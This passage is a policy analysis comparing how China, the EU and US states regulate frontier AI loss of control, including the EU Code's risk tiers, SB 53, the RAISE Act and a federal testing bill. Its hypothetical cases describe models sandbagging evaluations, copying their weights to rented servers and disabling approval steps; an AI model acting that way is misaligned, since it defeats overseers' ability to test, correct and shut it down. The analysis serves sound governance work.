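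Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, produced a more detailed framework that covers loss of control and other severe risks. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its development or deployment. Unlike the TC260 warning, the framework links a test result to a decision, but it is voluntary, so a developer can ignore it without breaking any law.

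In May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued joint guidelines on AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines define agents partly by their capacity for autonomous perception, according to Tang's *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (2026). They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the guidelines, developers are to get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

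These guidelines are more specific than the 2024 warning because they name things a developer should be able to do. For example, an official could ask the company behind a coding assistant to show that it can stop the assistant from deleting files without permission. But developers need only "improve" these abilities to follow the guidelines. A company that goes from blocking 20% of such deletions to blocking 30% has improved, even though most still go through. "Operational loss of control" may also mean an ordinary malfunction that involves no deception or copying, such as an agent repeating the same payment.

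Another version of the Reuters report, The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, calls the guidelines "rules" that "require" developers to act. Their official title, given in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), suggests they are weaker than that, because "implementation opinions" usually set policy for officials and industry without carrying penalties of their own. The guidelines are also meant to promote agents, and Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) connects them with the government's push for widespread use of AI by 2027.

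Unlike GB/T 45654-2025, the agent safety standard would be mandatory, so it could go further. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

### A signal or an empty phrase?

The 2024 warning may have been an early signal of regulation, since other parts of TC260-003 became part of a national standard in little more than a year. Loss of control has also gained attention at higher levels of government. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack outside systems. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 also calls for faster work on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of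 AI agents*.

The drafters of the national standard kept the earlier document's 90% pass mark but removed its sentence warning about deception, self-replication and self-modification.

The warning may instead have had no effect. Companies could not clearly breach it and did not have to report on it, and removing it did not change what they had to test. The standard that replaced it also has other priorities. CSET's introduction to an earlier draft, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), says the draft mainly aims to prevent content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. A model that deceives its testers but produces acceptable content would cause no problem under such a standard.

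The second view is a more convincing description of the clause's legal effect. The first has better support as a prediction, but most of that support comes from the later frameworks and the work on agents, which would point towards regulation even if TC260 had never written the warning. The Standard reports that Chinese policymakers generally see AI as powerful but governable through technical standards, regulation and state oversight. That gives them a reason to turn a concern about loss of control into a standard once they know how to test for it.

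The agent safety standard should show whether they have done so. If it required developers to test whether an agent can copy itself or behaves differently when it detects a test, and specified which results count as failure, much of the 2024 warning would have become a requirement. A standard that required only activity logs, access limits and an off switch could still make agents safer, but a company could meet it without looking for deception or self-replication.

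## How the European Union makes developers assess loss of control

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers all three abilities in China's 2024 warning: deception, self-replication and self-modification. Unlike the warning, it requires companies that sign it to assess their most capable models for loss of control, compare the results with written limits, and hold a model back if the risk is unacceptable. But each company sets its own limits, so two companies with equally capable models could reach opposite decisions without either breaking the Code.

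### From recital 110 to the Code of Practice

Recital 110 of the AI Act lists self-replication among the risks that deserve attention in general-purpose models. It also lists models that train other models, and control problems that arise when a model does not act as people intend. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties for providers.

The binding rules apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion calculations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, but can argue that its model is an exception. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts the number of companies with such models at 5 to 15. Because the threshold measures computation,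 not behaviour, it could miss a smaller model that is unusually good at copying itself, though the Commission can designate such a model individually.

Article 55(1) gives these providers four duties:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including the sources of those risks.
- They must record and report serious incidents.
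- They must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

The article doesn't mention deception or self-replication, and it doesn't state how much risk is too much. It leaves those details to the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, which turns the four duties into ten commitments. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board have since confirmed that the Code is adequate for showing compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Following it is still not conclusive proof that a company has met the Act's requirements.

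The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026 but left its core requirements unchanged, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

### How the Code defines deception and loss of control

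The Code's glossary defines deception as model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others". It explicitly includes sandbagging, in which a model detects an evaluation and then under-performs, so the definition covers deception of overseers as well as users. The word "systematically" excludes occasional mistakes. For example, a hotel chatbot that sometimes misreads the booking system isn't deceptive in this sense, but one that nearly always understates the number of free rooms is.

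An appendix to the Code defines loss of control as covering risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term more narrowly, for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An AI agent that ignores one shutdown command in a hundred might meet the Code's definition even if the second command always works, because nobody can reliably shut it down.

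Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists possible sources of systemic risk. It separates what a model can do from what it tends to do, and adds circumstances that could make either more dangerous. These entries are the most relevant to loss of control:

| Type of source | Relevant entries |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Deceiving people; knowing when it is under evaluation; evading human oversight; self-replicating, self-improving or modifying its own environment; automating AI research |
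| Propensities | Using its abilities harmfully, for example to deceive; resisting changes to its goals; seeking power; colluding with other AI systems |
| Circumstances | Access to tools and computing power; little human oversight; weights that someone could steal or leak |

None of these abilities is unlawful in itself. A company that finds its model can self-replicate must account for this in its assessment but may still release the model.

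The Code defines self-exfiltration but not self-replication. Each company can therefore choose among the researchers' competing definitions, so two companies could report different results for the same behaviour.

### The risks that every signatory must assess

Signatories must always assess four systemic risks, even if they believe their model is harmless:

- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
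- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- help with large-scale cyberattacks

They must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The Act's ban on deceptive techniques may not cover a chatbot that gives voters the wrong election date. The Code partly fills this gap by requiring the company that built the underlying model to assess before release whether the model could enable this sort of deception on a large scale, even if nobody has been harmed.

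Deception of overseers falls mainly under loss of control. The Code lists deception, self-replication and self-improvement as possible causes of such a loss, along with AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI, so the heading also covers some forms of self-modification.

### An invented model, step by step

Suppose a company that has signed the Code has trained a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, four times the threshold, and plans to sell it as a coding agent. The company chooses the numbers in bold below, because neither the Act nor the Code sets them.

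1. The company identifies the systemic risks. Loss of control is mandatory, so it goes on the list.
2. It writes scenarios for how the risk could arise. The Code asks for an "appropriate" number, and the company writes **three**. In one, the model is working on the company's own software when it finds a password to the server that stores its weights. It then starts a copy of itself on a rented machine.
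3. It analyses the risk by gathering background information, testing the model, working out how each scenario could unfold, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. It writes **50** test tasks, each covering part of the scenario, such as finding the password or renting the machine. The model gets **one** attempt at each task and completes 21, or 42%. The company rates the risk as "moderate", because the Code accepts estimates in words.
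4. It compares the score with its risk tiers, which are levels of ability that call for different safeguards. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company's lowest tier ends at **25%** and its middle tier at **60%**. The top tier is anything higher, and the company has said that it would not release such a model with its present safeguards.
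5. It adds a safety margin, in case the tests missed something, the model improves later or the safeguards fail. The margin must be "appropriate", and the company chooses **10** percentage points. This brings the score to 52%.
6. It decides whether the risk is acceptable. A score of 52% is in the middle tier, so the company decides that it can release the model with that tier's safeguards.
7. It puts the safeguards in place. In this case, it runs the model in an isolated environment and requires a person to approve any new network connection.
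8. It reports all of this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

The company could easily have reached the opposite decision about the same model:

| What the company does differently | Score with margin | Tier | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% + 10 = 52% | Middle | Yes |
| It uses a margin of 20 points | 42% + 20 = 62% | Top | No |
| It allows five attempts at each task, and the model completes 29 | 58% + 10 = 68% | Top | No |
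| It starts the top tier at 50% | 42% + 10 = 52% | Top | No |

Each of these choices is reasonable, and so were the original ones.

A sandbagging model would also distort the calculation. Suppose the model could complete 35 tasks, or 70%, but detected the test and underperformed. The 10-point margin would not cover the 28-point shortfall. The Code requires testing methods that reduce this risk, but a company cannot tell how large a margin it needs without knowing how much its model is underperforming.

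### How much freedom the company has

The company must describe its tiers in a Safety and Security Framework, the document in which a signatory explains how it manages systemic risk. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on sale. These deadlines make it harder for the company to choose the tiers after seeing the test results, though it could still do so by updating the framework later.

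Suppose the company's next model scores 75% and reaches the top tier. The Code always requires one tier that the model has not reached, so the company must add a higher one, perhaps starting at 90%. It could also decide that a score of 75% is acceptable after all. It would have to explain the change in a changelog and send the new framework to the AI Office within five business days of approving it, but it would not need the AI Office's permission.

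The company can also choose what its tiers measure. The Code requires tiers for loss of control as a whole, not for each possible cause, so a company could base them on how well a model automates AI research and have no tier for self-replication. This could well happen, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both downgraded self-replication in their safety policies. The AI Office could object that such tiers are not "appropriate", but it would have to argue this case by case.

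### When the company must hold a model back

Measure 4.2 of the Code allows a company to develop, use or sell a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The rule therefore also applies to a model that the company keeps on its own servers but that could copy itself elsewhere.

A company must complete the full assessment before the model goes on sale and repeat it after important changes. During development, it can run lighter tests at points it chooses, such as each time it doubles the computation used in training. A company that chose these points badly could miss a dangerous ability in a model it was already using internally.

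If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must act before going any further. It can keep the model off the market, restrict who may use it, or withdraw it if it is already on sale. It must also add safeguards and then repeat the assessment.

Suppose the company wants to give the coding agent a tool for renting servers four months after its release. With this tool, the model completes 31 of the 50 tasks (62%), which puts it in the top tier even without a margin. The company cannot simply switch the tool on for every customer. It might offer the tool only to customers it has vetted and have a person approve each rental, but before releasing the change, it would have to complete a new assessment showing that these measures made the risk acceptable.

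Competition makes Measure 4.2 harder to follow. Some companies' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses that let them go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe one. The argument is that one more such model adds little danger. If every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the limit for all of them.

The AI Office discussed marginal-risk clauses with signatories on 17 July 2026, at the fourth meeting of a taskforce it chairs. It told them to use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* adds that companies must meet strict requirements on evidence and procedure. The Code itself doesn't mention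 marginal-risk clauses, so this guidance is the AI Office's interpretation of the Code, not a new rule.

At the same meeting, the AI Office explained how companies can monitor a model after release using data on how customers use it. This data could help companies detect a model that deceives its overseers. For example, it should show if a coding assistant that asked permission before deleting files during tests stops asking once customers are using it.

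### What the AI Office receives

By the time a model goes on sale, the company must give the AI Office a Model Report. For the invented coding agent, the report would contain:

- the reasons why the company considers the risk acceptable, including its safety margin
- the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- the results of the 50 tasks, how the company scored them, and at least five random samples of what the model did
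- the safeguards and their known limits
- any available reports from outside testers
- an account of who or what influenced the decision to go ahead

The second item could be especially useful. If the company wrote that its reasoning depends on the model being unable to rent servers, the plan to add a tool for renting them would clearly require an updated report.

The company must also update the report every six months if the model is among its most capable, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. It can deliver a report up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter version straight away and the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. The company has to publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

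Most of the precise numbers in the Code are deadlines or amounts of documentation. An official could easily prove that a report was three weeks late or had only four samples, but it would be much harder to prove that a safety margin of 10 points should have been 20.

The Code also lets a company forgo outside testers for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score no higher than the earlier model on a set of simple benchmarks, and have no known differences that would make it riskier. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, could meet the benchmark condition and would then face less scrutiny than if it had performed at its full ability.

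### Who has signed and who has not

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the other signatories are smaller companies without a model above the threshold, so for now they have little or nothing to do under this chapter.

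Infobae's *Desde las marcas de agua hasta la ciberdefensa* (2026) reports that OpenAI has written a separate governance framework for its most advanced models, explaining how the company adapts its safety practices to the Code and other new legal requirements.

Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and the list has shrunk since Newswav counted about 26 names in 2025.

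Companies that do not sign the Code lose some legal certainty, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) points out, but Article 55 still binds them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must show by other adequate means that they comply, and report their measures to the AI Office. They should also explain why those measures are sufficient, for example by comparing them with the Code's. The AI Office may send them more requests for information and for access to their models, because it knows less about how they work. For signatories, it focuses on whether they follow the Code.

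If the company with the coding agent had not signed the Code, it could have asked an independent panel to approve each release instead of using tiers. It would have had to convince the AI Office that the panel controlled the risk well enough to meet Article 55. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code informs the Commission's assessment of such alternatives, so it affects even the companies that reject it.

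A non-signatory would also struggle to leave loss of control out of its assessment. When its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, the Commission named loss of control and harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, without limiting this to signatories (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

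### Should companies set their own limits?

In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including computation figures and test results, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The computation figures determine whether a model is above the threshold.

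GovAI makes the related criticism that the rules on biological risk give companies so much discretion that their methods, baselines and report formats differ, making the results hard to compare. The same is probably true of loss of control, where there is even less agreement on what to measure. If one company reports a score of 42% on its own 50 tasks and another reports 30% on a different set, the AI Office can't tell which model is better at copying itself.

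The Code contains some protection against this. In most cases companies must bring in independent testers, although the companies appoint them and make the final decision. A company can also meet the Code's rules on responsibility by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets these rules and gives companies a checklist. Separating the roles makes it less likely that someone under pressure to launch a product also decides whether it is safe, but both executives still work for the same company.

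The main defence of the Code is that fixed limits would become outdated. Samwald and colleagues point to the rapid pace of AI development and want companies to keep up with the state of the art, but a number written into law would not change with it. If legislators had set a limit of 20% on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests when the success rate was 5%, that limit could have blocked useful models two years later, when the rate was 60%. This could have happened even if better safeguards had made the same score less dangerous. Developers might also have trained their models to do badly on those particular tests.

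A critic could answer that a limit is meant to block models whose abilities have grown this quickly. Legislators could still raise the limit, but they would have to do so openly and give reasons, whereas a company can raise its own limit when it has a product to sell.

The defence is convincing against a permanent number in the Act, but less so as a reason for every company to write its own test and choose its own margin. The AI Office could publish a common set of replication tasks, replace them regularly and ask every company to report its results in the same way. Companies could still set their own tiers, but officials could see when one company's limits were much looser than everyone else's. Models might learn to recognise a common test, so companies would need to keep some tests of their own.

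The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. It can issue guidance in the meantime. The European Commission will invite signatories to sign any updated version but cannot make them do so.

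## United States laws on frontier models that evade control

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined the most powerful AI models partly by whether they could evade human control through deception. Companies training the largest models had to report their safety tests to the federal government until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a way to fully shut down a model before they began training it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that critics called this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, since a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot shut down other people's copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis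 for a narrower law, SB 53.

Congress has not passed a law on loss of control, so the binding rules come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have laws with almost the same wording. Each requires large developers to publish how they manage the risk that a model evades control, but none limits how much of that risk a developer may take.

### Which developers California's law covers

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The hypothetical coding agent in the EU example, trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, would need a full assessment in Europe but would fall outside the California law.

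The count includes later training, so if a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. A company that downloads someone else's model and adjusts it slightly is probably not covered, because a frontier developer must itself have used that much computing power.

Most of the duties fall only on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Legislators raised this figure from $100 million while narrowing the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A start-up with $50 million in revenue could therefore train a model above the law's computing threshold without having to assess whether it can copy itself. It would still have to report serious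 incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The legislature acknowledged in the statute that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, which may require another law.

### When evading control is a catastrophic risk

The main duties in SB 53 concern "catastrophic risk", which combines a type of behaviour with a level of harm. The behaviour can be any of these:

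- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

There must also be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The statute requires both the behaviour and the risk of harm, although the Future of Privacy Forum lists them as alternatives.

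Suppose a model copies itself to a rented server and runs up a $300,000 bill before anyone notices. It has evaded its developer's control, but the damage is far below $1 billion. Because the definition covers possible harm, the developer would also have to consider what the copy could have done. The risk could qualify if the model is good at hacking, since a copy that nobody can switch off might attack a power grid. It probably doesn't qualify if the model can do little except copy itself.

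The statute does not define "evading". A coding assistant that disables an approval step and deletes files has fairly clearly evaded its user's control. A model that deliberately underperforms on tests is a less clear case, because it misleads its testers but may otherwise follow every instruction. The law mentions deception of the developer only in its definition of a "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state.

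In a finding at the start of the act, California's legislature lists loss of control among the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. Like a recital in EU law, a finding creates no duties for developers.

### What a large developer must publish

A large frontier developer must write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten topics. These are the most relevant to deception and self-replication:

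- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies as a result
- how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- its use of outside assessors
- its protection of unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties"
- how it manages risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms"

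The topic on weights seems to be mainly about thieves and disloyal employees. It is unclear whether a model that moves its own weights counts as an "internal party", though many of the protections against those people would also help against such a model.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Anthropic and OpenAI both downgraded self-replication in their earlier safety policies. A large developer that did this in its framework now would have to explain it publicly if the change was material.

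The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The public therefore sees more than under the EU's Code of Practice, but the California report can contain much less detail than the EU's Model Report. For example, it need not include samples of what the model did in tests. The developer can also redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security.

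### Models used only inside the company

Transparency reports are due when a model is released, which may be months after the company's own engineers start using it. A model used internally may also have more opportunity to escape control. If engineers let it work on the company's training software, it may need only a password to access its own weights.

SB 53 covers this period through the framework and through confidential summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services. A large developer must send the office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. An authority could therefore learn about a dangerous internal model well before release, and earlier than it would from an EU Model Report.

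The words "any assessment" leave a gap because the statute does not set how often a developer must assess its internal models. The developer's framework must describe how it assesses them, and the developer must follow that framework. If the framework provides for one assessment a year, the developer may have nothing to send in the other three quarters. The public will not see the summaries. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed internal risk assessments from the public disclosure requirements in response to opposition.

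### Two companies with the same test result

The same committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which gives cautious companies a reason to be vague.

Suppose two large developers each test a new model on 50 self-replication tasks, and each model completes 35. The first developer has stated in its framework that it will not release a model that completes more than 30. The second developer's framework states that senior staff will consider the evidence on autonomous behaviour and decide whether release is appropriate.

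If both companies release their models, only the first has broken the law, because it failed to comply with its own framework. The second complied with its framework because it can show that senior staff held a meeting. The company that made the clearer promise therefore faces more legal risk, even though the models are equally capable.

The first company could also raise its limit from 30 tasks to 40 and then release the model. It would have to publish the new limit and its reasons within 30 days, and customers or journalists might object, but SB 53 does not let an official reject the new limit for being too high.

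Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. This exception matters when a model deceives its developer. If a model could complete 45 tasks but deliberately completes only 20, the company might truthfully publish the score of 20 and wrongly conclude that the risk is low. This would falsely reassure the public, but the company would probably not have broken the law unless it ignored signs that the model recognised the test.

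### What New York and Illinois changed

New York first passed a stricter law. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes that she signed on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the original text with one close to California's and removed the prohibition. The law now takes effect in January 2027.

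The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's SB 53, including the clauses on evading control and acting without meaningful oversight. It also uses California's wording on models that use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". The findings differ slightly, in that New York's mention catastrophic risks in general but omit California's examples, which include loss of control.

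Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the same definitions and has no findings at all. The main differences between the states are in how much a developer must explain and who can ask for more:

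| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks only from January 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail" how the developer "handles" each topic | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office agrees to | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, with a role for the state agency in agreeing to it |
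| Notable addition | None; California's was the first of the three laws | A state office can require further reporting | Independent auditors check compliance every year |

The words "in detail" could matter for the company whose framework promises only a discussion among senior staff. A New York official could argue that this promise does not describe in detail how the company sets its thresholds. The same framework would be easier to defend in California.

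New York's new office, within the Department of Financial Services, can also adopt regulations. It could ask every large developer to report replication tests in the same format, so the results would be easier to compare. The New York State Senate text specifically allows additional reporting and publication requirements. It does not expressly allow the office to set a maximum score or ban a release, and a developer would probably challenge such a rule in court.

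Illinois's audits are likely to be less useful when a developer's framework is vague, because the auditor checks whether the developer did what the law and that framework require. An auditor could confirm that the senior staff met without judging whether they should have approved the model. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, which should help researchers compare them.

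The laws are deliberately similar. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that lawmakers in Illinois wanted a "de facto" national standard and that industry lobbyists had urged them to create one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three definitions of catastrophic risk "virtually identical". A developer can therefore write one framework for all three states. However, the other two states also copied California's main omission, which is that its law sets no common test or limit.

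### A federal bill that defines scheming

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill with much more explicit wording. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines "scheming behavior" as "behavior by an AI system to deceive human designers or operators". The definition includes trying to subvert oversight or shutdown and hiding the system's true capabilities and objectives, so it clearly covers sandbagging.

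The bill also addresses the other two abilities in China's 2024 warning. It would require a report to Congress to cover self-replication, and its definition of "artificial superintelligence" includes a system's potential to modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could circumvent human control.

Every developer of a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue, would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy:

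1. The developer gives the department whatever materials it needs, which may include the code, training data and weights.
2. The department offers standardised and classified tests, including attempts by skilled attackers to make the system misbehave.
3. It gives the developer a report on the risks and recommends ways to contain them.
4. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, it sends Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, which could include licensing.

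A developer that did not take part in the testing programme could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark for the tests, so a developer that cooperated could still release a model that hid its abilities in 40 out of 50 of them.

The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is much broader than the clause in the state laws. It includes any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", with no minimum level of harm. A translation tool that answers in English when asked for Spanish would meet the definition. A ban based on it would be unworkable. Its breadth causes fewer problems in a testing programme, where it mainly determines what the department collects data on. The department would still need to separate trivial errors from attempts to avoid shutdown.

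The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns about superintelligent AI, supports the bill. MIRI's governance team argues in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that testing would give the government "much-needed situational awareness" and prepare it to act later. One drawback is that handing over weights would create another copy to protect. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reports that the White House had warned that regulation could slow innovation and weaken the United States in competition with China. The last action recorded in WTFVote's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

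### The White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, apparently because of their cybersecurity risks (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). On 29 September he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. He described the approach as corporate "self-policing".

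Each company agreed to four layers of control: internal safeguards, a team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies' commitments to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and deployment and to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

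The second promise would cover a model that broke into a server to store a copy of itself, but it would not clearly cover one that copied itself using access it already had. None of the four layers mentions deception or self-replication by name, although a company that took "alignment" seriously would presumably look for deception. The accord also lets each company choose its own auditor and tests, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

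A company that ignores the accord breaks no law, but state law could make the accord's promises binding. If a large developer copies them into its California framework, SB 53 requires the developer to keep them. SB 53 also requires a framework to describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on best practices. A common replication test that began as a voluntary practice could therefore end up in the published frameworks, though a developer could explain that it had chosen a different test.

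The White House has since concentrated on terminology and coordination. An executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and called for a proposed federal definition within 60 days. The order applies its term to AI in general, whereas the Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses "artificial superintelligence" only for systems that match or exceed humans in most domains and might escape control. On 4 October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring report that the force will deliver a study of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027.

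### Could the federal government override the states?

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws by passing a federal one. It considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but did not pass it, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) recounts. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to replace many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration still needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to block one.

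The main argument for pre-emption is that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. This argument is weaker against the frontier laws than against state AI laws in general, because the three states copied each other closely. The remaining differences in deadlines and paperwork add some compliance costs, but the affected companies have revenues above $500 million and can probably afford them.

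A federal law with common tests for deception and self-replication could be stronger than any of the state laws it replaced. A moratorium on state laws with no federal duties would remove the obligation to publish and follow a framework. Companies that have signed the EU's Code would still have to assess loss of control for models they sell in Europe, but Americans would see less of the results.

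California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal law or guidance document. Illinois allows this for its whole act, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits. The accord would not qualify in any of the three states because its four layers contain no standards for reporting incidents.

### Should the law require disclosure or set limits?

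The case for disclosure laws is partly practical, because legislators who insisted on binding limits might have ended up with no law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York dropped its ban on deploying unreasonably risky models, while the disclosure laws attracted broad support. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Anthropic supported SB 53, which it would have to comply with.

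Beginning with disclosure also makes scientific sense, because researchers still disagree about how to define and measure self-replication. In his veto statement, Newsom asked for regulation based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities are developing, and published assessments could supply some of that evidence.

California's legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but SB 53 makes reporting mandatory without standardising the tests. If each company measures something different, nobody will be able to compare the reports, and after five years legislators might be little closer to knowing where to set a limit.

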